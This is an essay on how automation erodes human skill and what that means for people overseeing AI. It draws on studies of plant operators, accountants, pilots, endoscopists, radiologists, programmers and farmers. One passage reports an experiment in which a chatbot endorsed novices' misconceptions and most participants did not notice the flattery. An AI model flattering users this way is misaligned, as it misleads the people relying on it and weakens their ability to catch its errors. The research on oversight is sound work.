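Bainbridge thought that operators learn how an industrial plant behaves only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. She thought people taught in a classroom without practical exercises would understand little and soon forget it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The Swedish robot owners who got to know cows in a milking parlour may be in the same position as those former operators.

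She also doubted that people could monitor automation reliably. According to the vigilance studies she cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who run a process by hand do notice odd behaviour in the readings they use to control it, though they may be just as bad at noticing changes in other readings.

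Some automatic controls also hide faults that develop slowly. The controller compensates for the fault, so the readings stay normal until it can no longer do so. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Her boldest claim is that monitoring can be an impossible task. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, she asks, how can a human decide which of the computer's decisions to accept? This seems too strong for farming, where someone who knows the field can spot a misplaced strip of gravel even if they can't match the computer's calculations. The argument is more worrying where the computer has all the information the person has.

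Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument supported by other people's studies, and she did not measure how much skill any group of operators had lost. She ends her discussion of training with another irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because operators so rarely have to intervene.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, traced such a loss at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. They found it by chance while studying automation in accountancy, and drew on 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020.

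The skill was fixed asset accounting, which means tracking how a client's buildings, machinery and other long-lasting property lose value. The country's tax rules and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so accountants have to keep track of the difference. If they neglect it for several years, the source of the mismatch is hard to find. Around 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced reports formatted like the tax form.

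Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe what followed as a set of feedback loops. The accountants could lighten their work by getting better at it, which took years, or by leaving it to the software, which helped at once. They noticed no errors in the software, so they came to trust it completely. They then stopped following its calculations, lost interest in keeping up with tax law and sent its reports to the tax office without examining them. As their skills faded, the work became harder to do without the software, which gave them another reason to rely on it.

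A second feedback loop involved managers. Because the software saved time and nothing seemed to go wrong, they saw no need to enforce training. They appointed one employee to attend outside courses and teach the others, but did not test what the others knew. One accountant, Amy, recalled often tuning out during the internal sessions because she thought the software already handled everything.

The accountants also lost a source of feedback. Before the software arrived, the tax office regularly asked them about errors and unclear entries, which showed them where they were going wrong. These questions then dwindled to almost none, though this was good for clients. When one did arrive, another accountant, Mary, copied and pasted the software's suggested answer.

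The software could show how it had reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may even have encouraged reliance on the software, because people felt reassured that an explanation was there if they needed it.

In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no such functions, and the one employee with up-to-date training left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office asked about balance sheets that did not match. The old software had always allocated the differences in depreciation (loss in value), and nobody had been doing it since the switch. "We kind of didn't even know" that it did this, Amy said. Consultants from the software's maker had to trace the error. The firm then made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. Meanwhile, the accountants used old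 files to work out how the software had calculated its figures. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points of the work, so their case looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm, had known the task well but still felt uncertain how to do it once the software was gone.

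Only four of the interviewees had lost skills themselves, and they were describing changes over several years. The case also provides little evidence about machine errors, since the software apparently worked correctly throughout. The accountants had stopped checking it, but there may have been no errors to catch. The error they later missed was their own omission. In an article for The Conversation, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. He may be right that the software was worth having, since it gave the firm seven years of faster work with fewer errors.

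### Which flying skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines which manual flying skills airline pilots keep when they work in automated cockpits. The researchers had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, fly a simulator with different amounts of automation.

The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer) off. Even so, when they flew the arrival without either aid, they went off course on only one of 48 occasions. They missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than they did with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

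The pilots did much worse without the computer that keeps track of the route. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older radio navigation equipment, but only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach (the climb away after abandoning a landing) without a significant navigation error. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Casner told Inside Science that pilots had to build a picture of where they were and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

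The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the system that would have warned the pilots:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
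| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but noticing was not enough to keep them at the right altitude. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from it. A pilot has to work out which instrument to believe while still flying the plane, whereas the vineyard workers could puzzle over a poor crop for months. The pilots may also have noticed the problem more often than they would on an ordinary flight, since people in a simulator expect trouble.

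About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation is doing. But some pilots may just be more easily distracted, and a sample of 16 is too small to tell which explanation is right.

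Unlike the colonoscopy study, this one had no earlier measurements, so the skills may always have been weak. Better evidence that skills fade comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but the pilots' ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

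In the practice model, this would mean that d differs between skills. If d were 0.01 for steering instead of 0.1, a pilot who steered by hand only a tenth of the time would still settle at 0.75. Practice may therefore help most with the skills that fade fastest, whereas hand-flying with the navigation computer on mainly exercises skills that last anyway. The content of the practice matters too. Pilots whose airline training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

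### Does a good judge have to be a practitioner?

The pilots could still steer well but had more trouble keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults, which suggests that judgment can fade faster than the ability to carry out a task. The accountants seem to have lost both together. Neither study tested whether doing a task makes people better at catching a machine's errors.

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested this with 18 people and a simple tracking task. Participants either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. From time to time, the way the cursor responded to the controls changed, and participants had to pull a trigger when they noticed. According to an earlier report by Kessel and Wickens, *The Internal Model*, one group controlled the cursor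 for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout.

People detected the changes faster and more accurately when they were in control. More importantly for oversight, people who controlled the cursor first later monitored better than those who started by monitoring. Three days of monitoring did not give the third group the same advantage, even with performance feedback after each trial. Monitoring first also gave people no lasting benefit when they later took control.

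It is less clear why people who control a system detect changes better than people who only monitor it. Kessel and Wickens suspected that people in control could feel a change through the joystick, but detection did not get worse when they removed the joystick's resistance in another experiment. People in control can also try a movement and see how the system responds, which people who only monitor it cannot do.

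Other experiments have produced conflicting results, and Gawron calls the research "sparse and contradictory". In one, people detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand and less than 40 percent when they monitored an automated version. But when Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, the pilots missed failures only in the part of the flying they were controlling by hand. One proposed explanation, from Rouse, is that control helps if it provides useful clues and leaves the person enough attention to use them. This may account for the difference, since landing blind is much harder than following a dot.

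These results conflict less if doing a task while overseeing it has a different effect from having done it before. Ephrath and Curry's pilots already knew how to land an aircraft, so their experiment shows that an experienced person may monitor better when not also controlling the aircraft. Kessel and Wickens found that earlier practice helped people who were no longer in control. Together, the findings suggest that overseers do better if they have done the work before but do not have to do it while checking. However, Kessel and Wickens's participants began monitoring immediately after three days of practice, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

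People may not need to do every part of a job to judge it well. In another experiment in Gawron's review, maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems that gave the same advice. Those who had to enter readings themselves took fewer wrong actions than those whose system did everything, and they approached problems more methodically after the researchers removed the support. The cotton farmers in Gujarat who left the manual work to others also ran successful trials.

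These cases still involve some contact with the work. People who have only ever watched a machine may not be able to judge it as well. Casner and colleagues give a similar warning about their most reassuring result. They found that pilots who had mastered steering early in their careers retained the skill well, but this may no longer hold if airlines emphasize it less when training future pilots.

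## What studies of AI-assisted work have measured

Researchers studying people who work with AI have measured how well they perform once they lose access to it, how much they learn about an unfamiliar task while using it, and how often they notice that its output is wrong. Noticing wrong output matters most for oversight, and the other two measures may not reliably predict it. For example, a doctor who finds fewer growths without AI may still recognise when the software has marked a harmless fold of tissue as a growth. Most researchers have not tested whether doing a task makes people better at catching a machine's errors in it.

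*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and bases its main findings on nine primary studies. Three tested what clinicians did when the AI was wrong, and one tested how well they worked without AI after a period of using it. None counted how many AI errors the same doctors caught before and after months of relying on AI. Sánchez chose the studies himself and did not try to be exhaustive, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the medical literature. Recent experiments with programmers, teachers and students also lack this before-and-after comparison of errors caught.

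### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video live and mark possible adenomas. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date of the procedure, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted procedures with those from the three months before the centres adopted AI. The 19 doctors had each performed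 more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4 percent). At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

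The doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 procedures. But these are rare enough that a modest change would have been hard to detect.

This was an observational study, and the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, which should have lowered the adenoma detection rate because adenomas are much more common in older people. They also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for more than a third of the patients.

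Workload is a more serious objection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with more procedures to do may hurry. Budzyń and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

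In the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their unassisted groups were also using AI on other days. The figures would also fit if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the extra work lowered detection both with and without AI.

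Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who was not involved in the study, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline, as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors might have redirected their skill, since a doctor who expects software to spot polyps may concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or on deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

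Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. They also agreed with other correspondents that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and harder to see. Their detection rate had not included these lesions.

Patients may still be better off when doctors use AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But many observational studies have found no such gain in everyday practice, so the benefit may depend on the clinic and the doctor. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and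 cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

### Does the loss last?

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

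| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The trial was fairly large but could still have missed a real decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, and those who kept practising may have improved for reasons unrelated to AI.

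Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A doctor who is used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less carefully on days without AI, then search carefully again once the software is permanently removed. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues supports this explanation, as doctors moved their eyes over less of the image when they had AI.

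A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Its doctors also alternated between procedures with and without AI, over about three years, and maintained their detection rates without it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, a letter from February 2026, the researchers say that doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance when unassisted, and suggest that they may have learned from the AI. But doctors can also improve over three years just by doing more colonoscopies.

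Polyp size might explain some of the disagreement. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mostly missed very small adenomas, which would fit the unchanged number of advanced ones, a similar decline in Norway would not have appeared in the trial's results.

### After ten minutes with a chatbot

Researchers outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI, which avoids many of the doubts about the Polish study, but their experiments usually last minutes instead of months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone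 three more problems.

People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these problems and skipped 20 percent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. Since wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check, which removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group. Weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the chatbot appeared. The AI group then solved 71 percent of the problems, against 77 percent for the control group, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The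 AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found larger differences. People who had used AI answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, against 89 percent for the control group, and skipped 8 percent instead of 1 percent.

Later performance seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61 percent said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. People who had access to the chatbot but said they had not used it solved 89 percent. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the most capable or motivated people may have done the work themselves.

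These results are weak evidence about the loss of an established skill, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Part of the gap may come from missed practice, because the control group had just worked through similar problems while many of the others had copied answers. Reduced motivation may explain the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. They tested everyone immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts an hour or a day.

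The drop in persistence may matter more for oversight than the drop in correct answers, because checking plausible results is often dull and a person who gives up sooner will check fewer of them. This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to check the chatbot's work.

### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at the same time, so they had no skill with it to lose. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help. All of them had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and then took a quiz without AI.

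The AI could write correct code for both tasks on request, but people with access to it were not significantly faster on average. Some spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions for it. People with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

The quiz is more relevant to oversight than most tests of learning, because Shen and Tamkin chose questions that test the skills needed to supervise AI. Participants had to find errors in code, work out what a piece of code does and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, since an AI can correct syntax errors. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they had to resolve errors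 alone.

The researchers watched everyone's screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they used the AI, which gave six patterns. In three of these, average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent, about the same as the control group's average or higher. People in one of the three had the AI write code and then asked questions until they understood it. Those in another requested an explanation along with the code, and those in the third asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves.

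In the other three patterns, people handed over the whole job, relied on the AI more and more, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors. They scored between 24 and 39 percent. People in the fastest pattern took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Those in the slowest took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent, so people did not necessarily learn more by spending longer with the AI.

Only 26 people used AI, so the six groups averaged about four people each, and they chose how to use it themselves. The randomised comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning overall. It cannot show that someone who normally delegates to AI would learn as much as the others by asking more questions, though this is a reasonable guess.

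This experiment is the best evidence so far of how never-skilling might begin, but it covers only one afternoon with one software library. Over a week of real work, the participants might have caught up by repairing broken code themselves, or fallen further behind if the AI repaired it for them. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a chat window. Newer programs write, run and correct code by themselves, so their users encounter fewer errors.

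### How often people catch wrong output

In the remaining experiments, researchers gave people wrong AI output and recorded what they did with it. People were usually poor at catching the errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three language-model agents that rates videos of teaching. Experts reviewed its ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They detected 29 percent of the two-point errors, 41 percent of the three-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors, which were the largest.

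These experts rarely changed their own ratings after noticing an AI error. They revised 21 percent of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right. The low rate of revision is not necessarily a problem, because an expert who disagrees with a wrong AI rating has good reason to keep their own.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested ordinary participants on logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. They received answers from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, along with various kinds of support. Explanations written by a language model helped most. With these, participants accepted 89.2 percent of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5 percent of its wrong ones.

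The value of this kind of checking depends on how accurate the AI is. Over 100 questions, these people would fix 19 of its 40 errors and overrule about six of its 60 correct answers, a clear gain. If the AI made only five errors and people behaved in the same way, they would fix two or three and overrule about ten correct answers, so the results would be better if nobody checked. People would probably defer more to a more accurate AI, so they would overrule fewer of its correct answers but also miss more of its errors.

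Sánchez describes a trial in which fifty physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, but it would explain why AI has helped more with finding cancers than with diagnosis. The difficulty of checking a diagnosis also resembles Bainbridge's worry about people who have to judge a computer that is better than they are.

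### Does experience help?

The clearest comparison of novices and experts is a 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
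|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were good. Long experience made a clear difference only when a suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that looked at results while its AI was working well would see little reason to pay for that experience. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Their advantage may not have come from practice alone, since they may also have been more confident or less willing to take advice from a machine.

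*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people who had never tutored followed wrong AI advice more often than experienced tutors did. The novices were still more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right and the tutors sometimes rejected its good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often than specialists do. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

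Experience seems to help less when the AI's error is a failure to flag something. An eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers included cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity on these cases was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI. A similar problem arises when a milking robot's list omits a sick cow. The sample was very small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

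Knowing about AI apparently doesn't replace knowledge of the case being judged. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

People are often unaware that they have been misled. Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave novices one chatbot that tended to endorse their misconceptions and another that corrected them. Seventy-one percent of participants did not notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite research in which people who relied more on AI became less accurate at detecting its errors but no less confident. They also discuss "mis-skilling", in which someone learns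 a flawed skill and mistakes this for genuine learning. A newcomer who learns from a subtly wrong explanation might later confidently approve the same mistake.

These rates are hard to apply to ordinary work. Thirty percent of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were 40 percent of the AI's exam answers. Most everyday systems make fewer errors, and overseers who seldom see an error are likely to check less carefully. On the other hand, carelessness in these experiments could not harm a patient or lose a harvest, so participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. Some of the problem may also have little to do with machines. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

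Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before independent researchers evaluated it. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the program had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can recognise a false alarm but cannot tell how many cases the program has missed.

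### Scenarios of lost oversight at work

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) classified 8,356 hypothetical workplace risks written by a language model. Of these, 1,420, or 17 percent, concerned workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging what an AI agent produces. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, the figure does not measure how common this loss of oversight is in real workplaces.

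The researchers took descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 jobs from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They gave each description to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for up to five ways an AI agent might cause harm. The model also labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent would assist or replace the worker. The researchers then had 45 workers rate the plausibility of examples from their own occupations, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5.

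The 17 percent is therefore a share of the model's answers and doesn't measure how often workers lose the ability to oversee an agent. A different model or prompt could have produced a different share. The prompt described the researchers' framework, which mentions that agents may encourage over-reliance, so it is unsurprising that many scenarios featured it. The model may also have repeated familiar worries from its training data. A second language model, which rated all the scenarios, gave them only 1.80 out of 5 for originality.

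La Malfa and colleagues collected 222 real incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study of agents, but they used these to extend their list of risk categories and did not include them in the 8,356 imagined scenarios. They point out that such databases contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported, and a gradual loss of skill is easy to overlook. Imagined scenarios can help a company decide what to look for. In 97 percent of the scenarios about eroding abilities, the agent was assisting a worker, not replacing one. This is a useful warning to managers who regard assistance as the safe option, but it still needs evidence from actual workplaces.

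### How strong is the evidence?

Sánchez's system for grading claims also works outside medicine. He calls a claim "demonstrated" if at least one randomised or prospective study with a proper comparison supports it, a "signal" if it rests on a single study or a weak design, and a "hypothesis" if it is plausible but nobody has tested it directly.

By this standard, Liu and colleagues showed a short-term loss, since in all three experiments people did worse immediately after losing the AI. Shen and Tamkin showed that AI can reduce what people learn from a new task. Both groups studied brief exercises, and neither showed that people had lost a skill they had before.

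The evidence for a long-term loss is weaker and contradictory. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal but does not discuss the Norwegian trial or the study by Okumura and colleagues, neither of which found a decline. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates still performed worse some time after AI-assisted coursework, but those students were learning the material for the first time. The accountants who could no longer do their old work lost the ability over several years, far longer than any of these experiments lasted.

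In many small experiments on impaired oversight, people missed a large share of AI errors, often half or more. Sánchez counts the medical experiments as signals because their cases were artificial, and nobody knows the rates in ordinary work. The further claim that long-term AI use makes people miss more errors is still a hypothesis. It has some indirect support, since programmers who learned with AI were worse at diagnosing faulty code and the radiologists with the least experience were the most easily misled. But the programmers were new to the software library they were using, and the radiologists' experience came from years of reading mammograms, so neither result shows what happens to experts who stop practising.

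## How far the farm evidence applies to overseeing AI

Nobody has yet counted how many AI errors the same experts catch before and after months of relying on it. Farmers have worked with automation for much longer, so their experience might fill part of this gap by analogy. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some of a machine's errors look normal to anyone who does not know the particular field, animal or case.
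2. Farmers gain much of that knowledge by doing the work themselves.
3. When a machine takes over the work, farmers lose some of the knowledge, and newcomers may never gain it, unless they get it some other way.
4. People who oversee AI are like these farmers in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore, people who hand their work to AI will probably get worse at catching its subtle errors, unless they keep up their knowledge some other way.

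### What the farm studies leave open

Local knowledge helps with some errors, such as the misplaced strip of gravel on a yield map. But a weighbridge is enough to show that a yield monitor reads too high, so only part of oversight depends on local knowledge, and nobody knows how large that part is.

The evidence that farmers learn by doing is also fairly good, though there are exceptions. The cotton farmers in Gujarat judged seed well even though others did most of the manual work, and some robot owners felt they understood their cows better after they stopped herding them. Spending time among the crop or the animals may matter more than doing the task. If so, a doctor who lets AI draft a diagnosis might keep much of their judgement by still examining the patient.

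It is much less certain that farmers lose their knowledge after they automate. None of the studies tested the same farmers' ability to spot errors before a machine arrived and again some years later. Stone did compare villages before and after they took up Bt cotton, but he measured yields and spraying. Most of the other evidence is what farmers said about themselves or what advisers said about their clients. The farmers had often chosen the technology and liked it, and manufacturers had put researchers in touch with some of them.

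Even the direct measurements don't show whether automation made farmers worse at finding sick cows. The technicians in Bavaria counted the sick cows that robots missed, but not how many of those the farmers found anyway. The study of seven Dutch farms comes closest, because it recorded how few mastitis alerts the farmers checked and how many real cases they missed as a result. But it had no figures for the same farmers in a milking parlour, and they may never have been good at finding mild mastitis.

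Self-reports would also miss the loss of a skill that farmers considered outdated. In *Towards a Method to Reflect on Foundational Structures*, the philosopher Bosschaert (2025) argues that farmers who assess their land and animals mainly on screens may eventually see no point in looking for themselves. Bosschaert cites two early signs of this. Some North American farmers said they had become less able to assess a field by eye and trusted their own assessment less. Some French livestock farmers consulted the data before visiting their animals and no longer believed in a relationship between people and animals.

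The North American farmers had noticed their loss of skill, so farmers can apparently still report it. Bosschaert offers the rest as a hypothesis and did not measure it. The farm studies can therefore suggest what to look for in a hospital or an office, but they cannot show how fast skill declines.

### AI models and cotton seed

People who use AI face all three of the obstacles to learning from results that Stone named: inconsistent effects, products they cannot recognise, and change that is too fast.

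In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured how inconsistent AI models still are. They wrote short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had three close variants, for a total of 136 sets of four. They ran every version six times on 18 models, then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in total.

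| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Models would fail less often in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, so the best models did better than a single person on one try.

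The pattern of a model's errors matters more for oversight than their number. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so a user who catches one mistake learns little about where to expect the next. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from those it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Asking again can expose an unstable answer, but it may not help when the model is wrong every time.

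Users' own sense of difficulty would also mislead them. The types of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. A person who looks at the picture can catch many of these errors in about a minute, but the answers give little reason to look. In 40 percent of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

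AI models can also be hard to tell apart. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 92.4 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 74.3 percent at a low one. People who use it through their employer's software may not know which setting they have. When Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A user who missed the announcement would not have known about the change, much like a farmer whose familiar packet held a different seed.

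AI models can change quickly. All 18 models in the comparison came out within about four months. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that developers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it.

AI users have many more chances to learn than cotton growers, who get one harvest a year. Someone who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day could learn its weaknesses in a week, if they find out which answers were wrong.

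### Where AI differs from farm machinery

People who oversee AI often don't find out when it is wrong. A cow with untreated mastitis may eventually look sick to everybody, but the errors in many AI outputs never become that obvious. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications sees how its hires perform but learns nothing about the good applicants it rejected. Programmers get quicker feedback, because faulty code often fails within seconds. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Farmers don't always get clear feedback either, since many cannot trace a loss to the machine that caused it.

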